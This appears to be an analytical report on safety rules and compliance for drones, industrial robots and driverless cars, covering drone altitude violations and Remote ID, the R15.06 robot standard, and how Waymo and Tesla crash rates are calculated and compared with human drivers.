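Drones must generally stay below 400 feet, although a commercial pilot may go higher when close to a tall structure. The FAA divides the map around many airports into squares with lower altitude limits, some of them zero, and pilots need permission to fly there. Most can get it through LAANC, an automated service that issued 688,716 authorizations in the first eleven months of 2025.

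Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida have used radio receivers to compare these rules with what pilots do. UAS Vision's *Drones Pose Increasing Risks to Aircraft, Embry-Riddle Study Confirms* describes an early study that detected 192 flights by 73 DJI drones near Daytona Beach airport in 13 days. A later study tested whether LAANC had made pilots more likely to ask permission. The researchers had expected illegal flights to fall by at least 30% within six months. General Aviation News (2020) reports that only 19 of the 271 flights they detected had approval for that place and time, and that 34.3% were above the legal altitude.

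A much larger sample comes from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025), which the FAA funded through ASSURE, its university research centre for drones. The team collected Remote ID signals near airports and heliports in Indiana and Florida, mostly between November 2023 and November 2024. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, 22.4% went above 400 feet and 12.9% reached 500 feet or more. About 14% of the drones' position signals, which reflect time in the air, came from above 400 feet.

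Not all of those flights were illegal. Wilder (2025), in *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds*, notes that the researchers did not separate violations from flights with special permission. Remote ID altitudes can also be wrong by up to 150 feet under the FAA's own specification. Counting only flights above 550 feet, which exceed the limit by more than that margin, leaves 668, or 11%. But the receivers could not detect drones that were not broadcasting, and the pilots of those drones may well be less careful about altitude too.

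The distribution of altitudes suggests that most pilots know the legal limit and keep to it, even though they have little reason to fear getting caught. In the 50-foot band just below the limit, 1,441 flights reached their highest point, compared with 694 in the next band down and 410 in the next band up. Some pilots apparently climbed until DJI's software stopped them. The company's app caps altitude at about 1,640 feet by default, and 51 flights peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, compared with nine in the band below and only one at any higher altitude.

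Commercial operators probably comply better than hobbyists. DJI's expensive enterprise models, the Mavic 3 Enterprise and its thermal-camera version, were less likely than other drones to exceed 500 feet. But the signal does not show why somebody is flying, so the researchers had to infer the purpose from the model.

Compliance was worse near airports, where it matters most. The table shows the results for the three airports that Wallace and colleagues examined in detail.

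| Airport | Flights in the FAA's mapped area | Above the map's ceiling | Matched to a LAANC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 53% | 19% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 48% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 26% | 32% |

In total, 43% of the flights exceeded the ceiling. Some operators had other forms of permission. Embry-Riddle, for example, holds several FAA waivers to fly next to the Daytona Beach airport, which may help explain the many ceiling violations there. However, LAANC approvals were concentrated at the edges of the mapped areas, while the drones tended to fly closer to the airports. That pattern might be due to exemptions or to pilots who never asked for permission.

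The share of flights with approval was higher than the 7% in the 2020 report, but this does not show that pilots became more compliant. The earlier study took place elsewhere or under different conditions, and a receiver that depends on Remote ID detects only drones whose pilots already follow at least one rule.

All of these flights took place while DJI's geofence was in force, so it did not keep drones within the FAA's ceilings. Wallace and colleagues predict that removing the geofence will lead to more flights into restricted areas. A follow-on project, summarized in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, collected data through December 2025 and still found a "significant share" of flights above the airport ceilings. To measure the effect of the removal, researchers would need to compare the same places before and after January 2025.

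A pilot who follows the map can still create a danger. At one Daytona Beach hospital, LAANC offered approvals for flights up to 100 feet above the main helicopter pad. A separate rule forbids drones from interfering with heliports, but aviation charts and drone-planning apps often omit heliports, so a pilot may not know one is there.

### Who complies with Remote ID, and who checks

The FAA issued its Remote ID rule in January 2021 and gave drone operators until 16 September 2023 to comply. Four days before the deadline, it announced that it would generally not penalize them for noncompliance for another six months. Add-on transmitters for older drones were scarce, and the agency had not finished processing applications for flying fields where drones may operate without Remote ID.

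By April 2025, thirteen months after the grace period ended, owners had recorded Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones. The share is probably higher among drones in regular use. In the Embry-Riddle study, 90% of the drones that receivers detected appeared in only one calendar month, which suggests that many registered drones are rarely flown, although some owners may have flown elsewhere.

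The rule also exempts many of the drones people now buy. Recreational drones of 250 grams or less need neither registration nor Remote ID. That weight class made up 32% of the drones whose weight the researchers could identify, and its use was rising. The FAA has limited ways to learn about unregistered pilots, because it draws the sample for its operator survey from its registries.

Remote ID deters violations only if someone receives the broadcasts. The FAA proposed that drones also send their data over the internet, but dropped this after public objections and technical difficulties. The final rule requires only a local Wi-Fi or Bluetooth broadcast. The company that supplied the Embry-Riddle receivers estimates their range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. The United States has no unified network of receivers.

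Local police were poorly prepared to identify drone operators. In 2024 GAO reported that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. One force thought the signal could help its work but did not know how to use it. To identify a drone's owner, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents nationwide, who also handled cases such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, whereas nearly 90% of the flights in the Embry-Riddle study lasted less than 35 minutes.

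The lack of training probably mattered more than the slow replies. Most new drones broadcast their own position and the pilot's, and a suitable phone can receive the signal. An officer who knows this can find the pilot without first learning the pilot's name. GAO interviewed only 23 law enforcement and drone groups, not chosen at random, so its findings do not show how many forces had the same problem. But all seven law enforcement agencies it asked about the FAA agents said that relying on them would significantly delay a response.

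In January 2026 the FAA documented a new interface, DiSCVR, that gives authorized users a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorization records. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, opted out and has no direct access. At a public safety conference in Virginia in March 2026, FAA staff demonstrated an application for looking up Remote ID data. Based on this evidence, GAO closed two of its four recommendations.

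Police can now get the information faster, but these steps don't show that many do. One conference session will reach only a small fraction of the country's police departments. Homeland Security had expected to finish its application for officers by August 2025, but GAO still listed the related recommendation as open in 2026. The recommendation on live, networked data was also open because the FAA was waiting for its rule on flights beyond the visual line of sight.

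### What the robot standard asks of each company

R15.06, the American version of the international robot safety standard, divides safety work among the robot's maker, the integrator that builds it into a production line, and the employer that uses it. According to OSHA's manual for inspectors, companies should first design hazards out, then add guards and sensors, and rely on training and protective gear only for the danger that remains. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the maker and integrator, before the employer's staff use the robot.

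The maker of an industrial robot arm must supply instructions for safe operation and maintenance. Someone programming the arm from inside the fence uses a manual mode that limits it to 10 inches a second. The programmer also holds a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position. If the programmer lets go or squeezes the switch in alarm, the arm stops.

The integrator must assess the risks of the finished installation before it goes into service. The integrator lists the tasks people will perform, including cleaning and repairs, identifies the hazards in each, and chooses protections. Two identical robots need separate assessments, because one may stand next to a wall where the arm could trap somebody. If the robot is meant to touch people as they work, the integrator must also consider how hard it could hit them. The accompanying technical guidance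 sets different limits for different parts of the body.

The factory then has to keep the installation safe. It should train its workers, test how quickly the arm stops, and check that nobody has changed the safety settings. OSHA warns employers not to rely on the integrator alone. An installation can meet the standard when new and fail it a year later, after a technician fits a different gripper or edits the program. R15.06 mainly covers new installations. A separate technical report, listed on OSHA's robotics page, explains how to apply it to robots already in use.

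### The industry's claim about robot safety

Around 2019, Jeff Burnstein, president of the Robotic Industries Association, told Business Insurance that industrial robots had been safe partly because employers were following the voluntary standards. He gave no figures for how many employers followed them. His association had an interest in this claim because it had written the first American robot safety standard, in 1986.

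The claim is plausible, but a good safety record would not prove it. A fence around a robot can satisfy both R15.06 and OSHA's binding rule on machine guarding, so it is hard to tell which one led the employer to install it. Robots may also injure few people because few people work within their reach. A fair test would compare injury rates at similar factories that do and do not follow R15.06. Asking managers whether they follow it would be less reliable, since they may have bought a compliant installation and altered it later.

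OSHA citations could help test the claim, but they need careful reading because the agency cites employers under its general rules. Two accidents in its manual illustrate the main kinds of violation. In one, a worker walked into a running robot's space and was pinned against a post. The likely causes included inadequate perimeter guarding. In the other, someone accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot, which then struck his hand. A proper lockout would have prevented this. For a hazard that neither the guarding rule nor the lockout rule covers, such as a robot that works beside people and hits too hard, OSHA may have to use the general duty clause.

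OSHA's totals for guarding and lockout violations combine robots with presses, conveyors and other machines, so a researcher would have to read individual case descriptions to count the violations involving robots. That count would also depend on how many workplaces OSHA inspected, so fewer robot citations after the recent fall in inspections would not show that employers had become more careful.

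Large carmakers probably follow R15.06 more closely than small firms do. A company that buys hundreds of robots can require the standard in its contracts and employ engineers to check the result. A workshop buying its first robot may have nobody who can judge the integrator's risk assessment, and some employers integrate the robots themselves. OSHA notes that robots are spreading to restaurants, farms and delivery services, which have little experience with them. If adoption depends on expertise, compliance in car plants will be a poor guide to compliance in these newer workplaces.

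### Does legal force predict compliance?

A binding rule that nobody enforces could achieve less than a voluntary standard backed by lawsuits, purchasing contracts and inspections. The drone evidence offers some support for this. Around airports, where the FAA's rules are strictest, over two-fifths of the flights in the Embry-Riddle study exceeded the map's ceiling. About half of commercial registrations had no Remote ID more than a year after enforcement began. But over three-quarters of all flights stayed below the legal limit of 400 feet, and the number of flights dropped sharply just above it. A simple, well-known limit seems to influence most pilots even with little enforcement.

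Burnstein's claim does not show how many employers follow R15.06, although lawsuits and OSHA citations give them a reason to. Their compliance is also harder to observe than that of drone operators. A receiver beside an airport can record the altitude of every drone that broadcasts, whereas a robot's risk assessment stays in the factory's files and some of its safety settings are visible only on a screen. Drone operators may therefore look less compliant partly because Remote ID has made their violations easier to count.

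DJI's altitude cap is better evidence that a voluntary measure can achieve higher compliance than a law. Over a fifth of flights exceeded the legal limit, but almost none exceeded DJI's cap, because the drone itself enforced it. However, the cap was four times the legal limit, so it did little for safety at the altitudes where most violations occurred. Because no US rule required DJI to block flights near airports, the company could also remove that protection with a software update.

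## Crash rates of driverless cars

NHTSA's crash reports omit mileage, so outsiders can usually calculate a crash rate for a company's driverless cars only if the company volunteers its mileage. Waymo does, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. No comparable evidence exists for its current competitors.

### How to build a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, usually miles driven. To judge whether driverless cars have a good rate, researchers need a rate for human drivers calculated in the same way.

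Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers can easily go wrong in how they count crashes. On its Safety Impact data hub, Waymo gives the example of 2022, when US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each crash that involves one of its cars, so the second figure is the right benchmark. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look more than 70% worse if it were compared with the first.

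Differences in severity also complicate the comparison, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that few people would mention to the police. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers, by contrast, leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. One solution is to compare only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag went off. Another is to raise the human figure to account for unreported crashes. For example, if 32% of injury crashes go unreported, dividing the police count by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true total.

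The benchmark also has to come from similar roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day because the public traffic data are annual averages.

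### How many miles are enough

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive very far before its death rate is informative. If human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is at the low end of the US range since 2014 according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), an equally dangerous fleet would average 0.0109 deaths per million miles. Its chance of driving *n* million miles without a death would be e^(−0.0109*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* is 275. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

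One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 580 million. Proving a small improvement takes many more miles. If driverless cars were 20% safer than humans, a company would need about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement. If they were 80% safer, 580 million miles would probably be enough.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million at which a record without deaths would pass the test. But Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and its figures work out to three crashes in the combined category. If any of the three killed someone, passing the test would take more than 275 million miles. The national death rate is also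 a poor benchmark for cars that work mostly on city streets, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

Researchers therefore rely on more common outcomes, such as injury crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could pass the same test with less than a million injury-free miles. But software that avoids everyday collisions might still fail in a rare, deadly situation.

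### Waymo's record

Waymo's researchers and partners have published several comparisons of its cars with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reviews three of them. Two are by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo and cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The third is by Di Lillo and colleagues, in a project that the reinsurer Swiss Re led and Waymo staff co-wrote. It counts insurance claims by other people against the car's operator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a longer version of the Di Lillo study, covering 25.3 million miles.

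The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers work for IIHS, but they had to use Waymo's own mileage data. They started with the crash reports that all operators filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents with the automation switched off. They read each remaining description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes met this test, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

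| Study | Who did it | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) | Swiss Re with Waymo | 3.8 million | 76% fewer property damage claims; no injury claims |
| Longer insurance study | Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues (2024) | Waymo | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes; 80% fewer injury crashes |
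| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Data hub, to June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, based on Waymo's 64 crashes. The same calculation for Waymo's latest data gives 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious crashes. The range for serious crashes is wider because Waymo's cars had only three, compared with an expected 58. These intervals account only for random variation and do not include any error from a badly chosen benchmark.

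To account for unreported crashes, IIHS discarded Waymo crashes that seemed too minor to report, while Waymo raised the human injury rate to include crashes not reported to police. Both found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, which is more convincing than either result alone. Without Waymo's adjustment, its 82% reduction would fall to about 74%. IIHS's method probably understates Waymo's reduction slightly, because many people do not report crashes even when a reasonable person would.

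Waymo's record also seems to be improving. In their first 71.1 million miles, its cars had 34 crashes that set off an airbag in at least one of the vehicles. They had about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, so the rate per mile fell by roughly half even though the total number of these crashes more than doubled. Changes in where the cars drove may explain part of the fall, but the human benchmark hardly moved.

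### Empty cars and other objections

The most important objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to be hurt. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo. Jang analysed crash reports from all operators and found that someone was hurt in 44% of the more serious crashes involving occupied driverless cars, 14% of those involving empty ones, and 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

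Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Its reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit.

Miles driven without passengers affect Waymo's broader safety claims. In September 2026 the company announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its cars, and called the data "unequivocal". This figure estimates how many more injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same miles, including the empty ones. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's recent mileage in California was empty. If the share were half everywhere, and every passenger would otherwise have driven a private car, humans would have covered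 only half the distance. The reduction in injury crashes would then be 64% instead of 82%, and the number avoided would be about 330. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, so the true number is probably between 330 and 841.

A second group of critics, including Streetsblog USA (2026), argues that the average human driver is too low a bar, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. The insurance study did compare Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims. Car age therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, although a careful driver in a new car would be a stricter benchmark.

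Waymo's driverless cars do not seem to get hit more often than human-driven cars, although some critics suspect that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them. IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than humans did. Rear-end collisions still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, because the company has reduced them less than other kinds.

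The studies agree least about San Francisco. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA suggests that reporting to the police may be inconsistent. If San Franciscans report fewer minor crashes than people elsewhere, the crash rate for human drivers in the IIHS study is too low. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but there were too few crashes for the difference to mean much.

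These results may not apply to new conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, and its five cities have little snow. As Waymo expands, its existing record will cover a shrinking share of its driving.

### Tesla, Zoox and other operators without a reliable rate

Tesla has published too little driverless mileage for a useful comparison. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that the company made to investors in July. "Notable" is vague, but the claim could mean that nobody was hurt. At Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, with a 29% chance of having none. If nobody was hurt, Tesla's record is therefore consistent with its cars being much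 safer than human drivers or about 2.4 times as dangerous.

More recent figures for Tesla are counts rather than rates. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports eight crashes involving the Cybercab in the two months after its launch in Austin. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. The two in which someone reported an injury happened in tests at higher speeds with a safety driver aboard. In October NHTSA (2026) estimated that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis, but fleet size does not show how far the cars drove, because one may cover hundreds of miles in a day while another sits in a depot.

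Outsiders cannot calculate a national crash rate for Zoox either. IIHS attributed 10 police-reportable crashes to Zoox from 2021 to 2024, 50 to Cruise and 89 to Waymo, including crashes with a safety driver aboard. Zoox's lower total does not show that its cars crash less often per mile, because they may have driven far fewer miles. Researchers have had more success in California, where state regulators collect mileage data from permit holders. In 2024 Chen and Shladover compared driverless Cruise and Waymo cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

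### What crash reports can show without mileage

Crash reports without mileage can still show how a company's crashes differ from those of human drivers. Jang reduced 3,773 filings under the Standing General Order (SGO) to 2,450 distinct crashes and used a language model to classify each description. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The same was true of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, although that result depends more on the language model's classifications.

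In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit someone 0.12 times for every time someone hit them. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Excluding Waymo, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.14, but the sample was so small that the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This is mildly encouraging about the other operators as a group, but it does not show how often they crash, since a company's cars could have a low ratio and still crash far too often.

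SGO reports would be a poor basis for ranking companies even if all of them had driven the same distance, because companies fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Whether a car was towed is also a poor measure of damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to fleet operators having to collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage.

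The written descriptions are unreliable too, because the operators write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, which was given only the text, classified just seven of them that way. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues, who read every report, consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

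Crash totals for Level 2 systems are larger and even harder to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Tesla has far more cars with such systems on the road than a robotaxi company has robotaxis, and its customers may have driven more that month than in any earlier one. The four deaths are a good reason to investigate, but the total does not show whether the system is becoming more dangerous.

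### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla publishes safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its most advanced Level 2 system. Its executives have called a car using FSD ten times safer than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. In their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), they draw heavily on a Reuters investigation and make four main criticisms.

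1. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many towed vehicles have not set off an airbag, so the human total is too high. This is the most serious flaw, and the easiest to fix, because federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes.
2. Tesla compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older. The senators are right that this exaggerates the benefit, but probably not by enough to account for an 85% reduction. In the Swiss Re study, recent models had only about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the overall fleet.
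3. Tesla attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the SGO uses 30 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel after a dangerous manoeuvre and crashes six seconds later would not appear in Tesla's figures. The longer window also catches some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with, so Tesla should publish both counts.
4. Tesla relies on its cars to send in the data. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that does this, so the worst crashes may be the likeliest to go missing.

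Tesla concedes part of the fourth point in its safety report, where it says that poor connectivity or damage to a car's communication systems may affect its ability to capture some events. This warning does not address the other three points.

Even perfect statistics on FSD would not show how safe Tesla's driverless cars are. A human supervises FSD and prevents some of its mistakes from becoming crashes. Drivers also choose when to use it and may switch it off when driving becomes difficult.

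Tesla's critics also face problems with the data. In the pseudonymous newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes with Tesla's driver assistance have grown faster than mileage. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. But this comparison assumes that Tesla reported its crashes as completely in 2025 as in 2026, and NHTSA was auditing the company for late reports during that time. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD mileage within a year, which could raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

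Waymo's statistics are more trustworthy than Tesla's, mainly because Waymo does not control all of the data. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes and penalizes it for leaving any out, while Waymo provides the mileage voluntarily. It also publishes the identification number of each crash so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Tesla chooses which crashes to count, how to measure the distance and what to compare the results with. It also routinely withholds details of its SGO reports as confidential business information, which the senators say no other company does.

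The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report their mileage, fleet size and the method behind any public safety claim. The agency describes the SGO as an early warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That limit was reasonable when driverless cars were rare, but voluntary disclosure creates a bias that grows with the industry. Companies with good records have a strong incentive to publish their mileage while those with bad records can withhold it, so the published rates will tend to make the industry look safer than it is.

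### What the rates imply about regulation

Waymo offers a natural comparison because it operates in states with different rules. California requires permits, while Arizona and Georgia let companies operate without them, as Texas did for most of this period. The table uses Waymo's figures to June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes | Reduction in airbag crashes |
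|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, California | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| Austin, Texas | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

With the cities combined, the reduction in injury crashes is about 84% in California and 77% elsewhere. For airbag crashes, whose count depends less on who reports an injury, the reductions are 81% and 82%. The permits have no visible effect on Waymo's safety in these data.

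However, this comparison probably could not detect an effect. Waymo develops its driving software for all its cities, so any improvement to satisfy California would also protect people in Phoenix. The company also chooses where and when to launch, and may wait longer in places it finds difficult. Streets, traffic and police reporting differ between cities, and earlier software drove the older miles in Phoenix. Federal recall powers and lawsuits apply in all four states. A better test would follow several companies in one state before and after the state introduced permits, but that would require mileage data from every company.

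Waymo's success under fairly light federal rules is also weak evidence that such rules would work for every company. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and first opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. As club theory predicts for a market leader, it has reason to be careful whatever the law requires, but a new company that is short of money may not. California suspended Cruise's permits, which it had issued under the same rules as Waymo's.

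An industry average could easily hide a newcomer's high crash rate. If Waymo drove 95% of all robotaxi miles at its current injury crash rate, and another company drove the other 5% at twice the human rate, robotaxis as a whole would still have 73% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

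## Accident and injury data for drones and industrial robots

Waymo can divide its crashes by its mileage, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the hours American drones fly or the time people spend near factory robots. Most of the evidence on these machines therefore consists of counts, some of which depend heavily on what people notice and choose to report. Small crewed aircraft, whose makers have vouched for their own designs since 2004, provide a longer record of co-regulation and a usable accident rate.

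### Drone collisions, near misses and injuries

The smallest and most reliable data series for drones is confirmed collisions with aircraft. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), officials at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, counted 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States from 2006 to October 2024. Five of these incidents were midair collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

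Reported collisions need investigation because pilots often misjudge what hit them. In early 2017 the FAA said it had not verified any reported collision between a civilian drone and a civilian aircraft. The actual causes included birds, wires and structural failures. The NTSB's count may be too low, because it leaves out collisions that nobody reported or investigated. It is also out of date, because a drone struck a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025.

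Five collisions in almost nineteen years is about one every four years. At that rate, even if a rule ended collisions completely, about eleven years would have to pass without a collision before chance became an unlikely explanation. The recent rate is probably higher, because few people owned drones in 2006, but five collisions are still much too few to test whether a rule works.

Near misses are more common, but reports of them are more subjective because the pilot decides whether to file one and has to estimate the distance to a small object while passing it at high speed. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed pilots' voluntary reports to NASA and found that drones accounted for 122 of 240 near misses involving passenger planes at the 30 busiest US airports over the previous decade.

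The number of near misses also depends heavily on how they are defined. In 2015 two groups examined largely the same FAA reports. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, found that only 27 of 764 reports (3.5%) explicitly described a near miss. Researchers at Bard College classified 327 of 921 (36%) as close encounters, which included any drone within 500 feet of an aircraft. In 28 of those cases the pilot manoeuvred to avoid the drone, which is a better sign of danger than either total.

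Data on ground injuries are the least complete. Commercial pilots must tell the FAA within ten days if a drone seriously injures someone, knocks a person unconscious or causes more than $500 of damage to other property. Hobbyists flying under the recreational exception have no such duty. *Robotics in the Workplace* (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021) cites about 30 reported near misses or injury crashes involving recreational drones. That total is implausibly low for more than a million drones with exposed propellers, and it doesn't separate injuries from near misses.

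### Sightings and unknown flying hours

Pilots' reports of drone sightings make up the largest data series and attract the most news coverage. The FAA received 238 reports in 2014, 874 from February to September 2015, and 1,274 in the same months of 2016. More recently, the agency has reported more than 100 sightings a month near airports.

A reported drone sighting may involve a drone that posed no danger, or no drone at all. In December 2024, after widespread alarm in New Jersey, federal agencies said that over 5,000 tips had produced about 100 leads worth pursuing. The objects people reported included lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Trained pilots make fewer such mistakes, but they miss most small drones. In one flight test, pilots approaching a runway noticed a nearby drone on only about 30% of approaches. Pilots' reports leave out the drones they don't see, which may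 be the most dangerous. The number of sightings also depends on the weather, air traffic and how much people have recently heard about drones.

Dividing sightings by flying hours would help, but the FAA does not require ordinary commercial operators to report their hours, and hobbyists rarely record theirs. The number of drones is also uncertain. GAO cites an FAA forecast of more than one million commercial drones by the end of 2025, over twice the number registered in November 2025. Flying time per drone varies far more, since a delivery drone may fly all day while a photographer's drone goes unused for most of the year. The proposed Part 108 would require operators to report data that the FAA could use to monitor safety. Those data could produce the first dependable accident rate, although only for flights under the new rule.

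### Did the drone rules change anything?

None of these series shows a shift that can be credited to a rule. Owners had to register drones from December 2015, yet there were 46% more sightings in February to September 2016 than in the same months of 2015. Registration may still have discouraged some reckless flying, because Americans were buying drones quickly at the time. Part 107 followed in August 2016. It imposed safety limits but also made commercial flying much easier, so it could have made each flight safer while increasing total incidents. Sightings later levelled off as the fleet grew, but pilots may have become less inclined to report drones.

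Enforcement of the Remote ID rule for drones began in March 2024. Comparing public reports from before and after that date is almost useless because the New Jersey drone scare nine months later distorted the later reports. Using radio receivers to measure how often drones break altitude limits is a better way to test such rules than waiting for collisions.

The small number of collisions so far is also a weak guide to the risk of flights beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS), because most pilots during that period had to watch their drones and give way to other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers. Most relied on a receiver for ADS-B, a signal that many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. The receiver cannot detect a glider or crop duster that has no transmitter, and hills can block the signal. Department of Transportation officials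 told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid aircraft.

The alternatives also have faults. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up road traffic, and ground radar is hard to move. Extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something. GAO bases its account of these problems on interviews with operators, pilots' groups and researchers, and gives no failure rate for any of the technologies. It also found that the FAA's plan for detect-and-avoid technology had no milestones after 2026.

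Voluntary coordination has worked better between drones. In North Texas, delivery companies committed to a common standard for exchanging traffic data, and the FAA concluded that the industry could govern many aspects of such a system itself. Each company benefits from knowing where the others' drones are. But the standard does little to protect the pilot of a glider without a transmitter, who is outside the arrangement.

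### Light-sport aircraft, the longest record of co-regulation

Under a 2004 FAA rule, the maker of a light-sport aeroplane does not need the agency to approve its design. Instead, the maker signs a statement that the aircraft meets FAA-accepted ASTM standards. The rule originally limited these aeroplanes to two seats and, for models that operate from land, a weight of 1,320 pounds. The proposed Part 108 would apply the same method and weight limit to drones.

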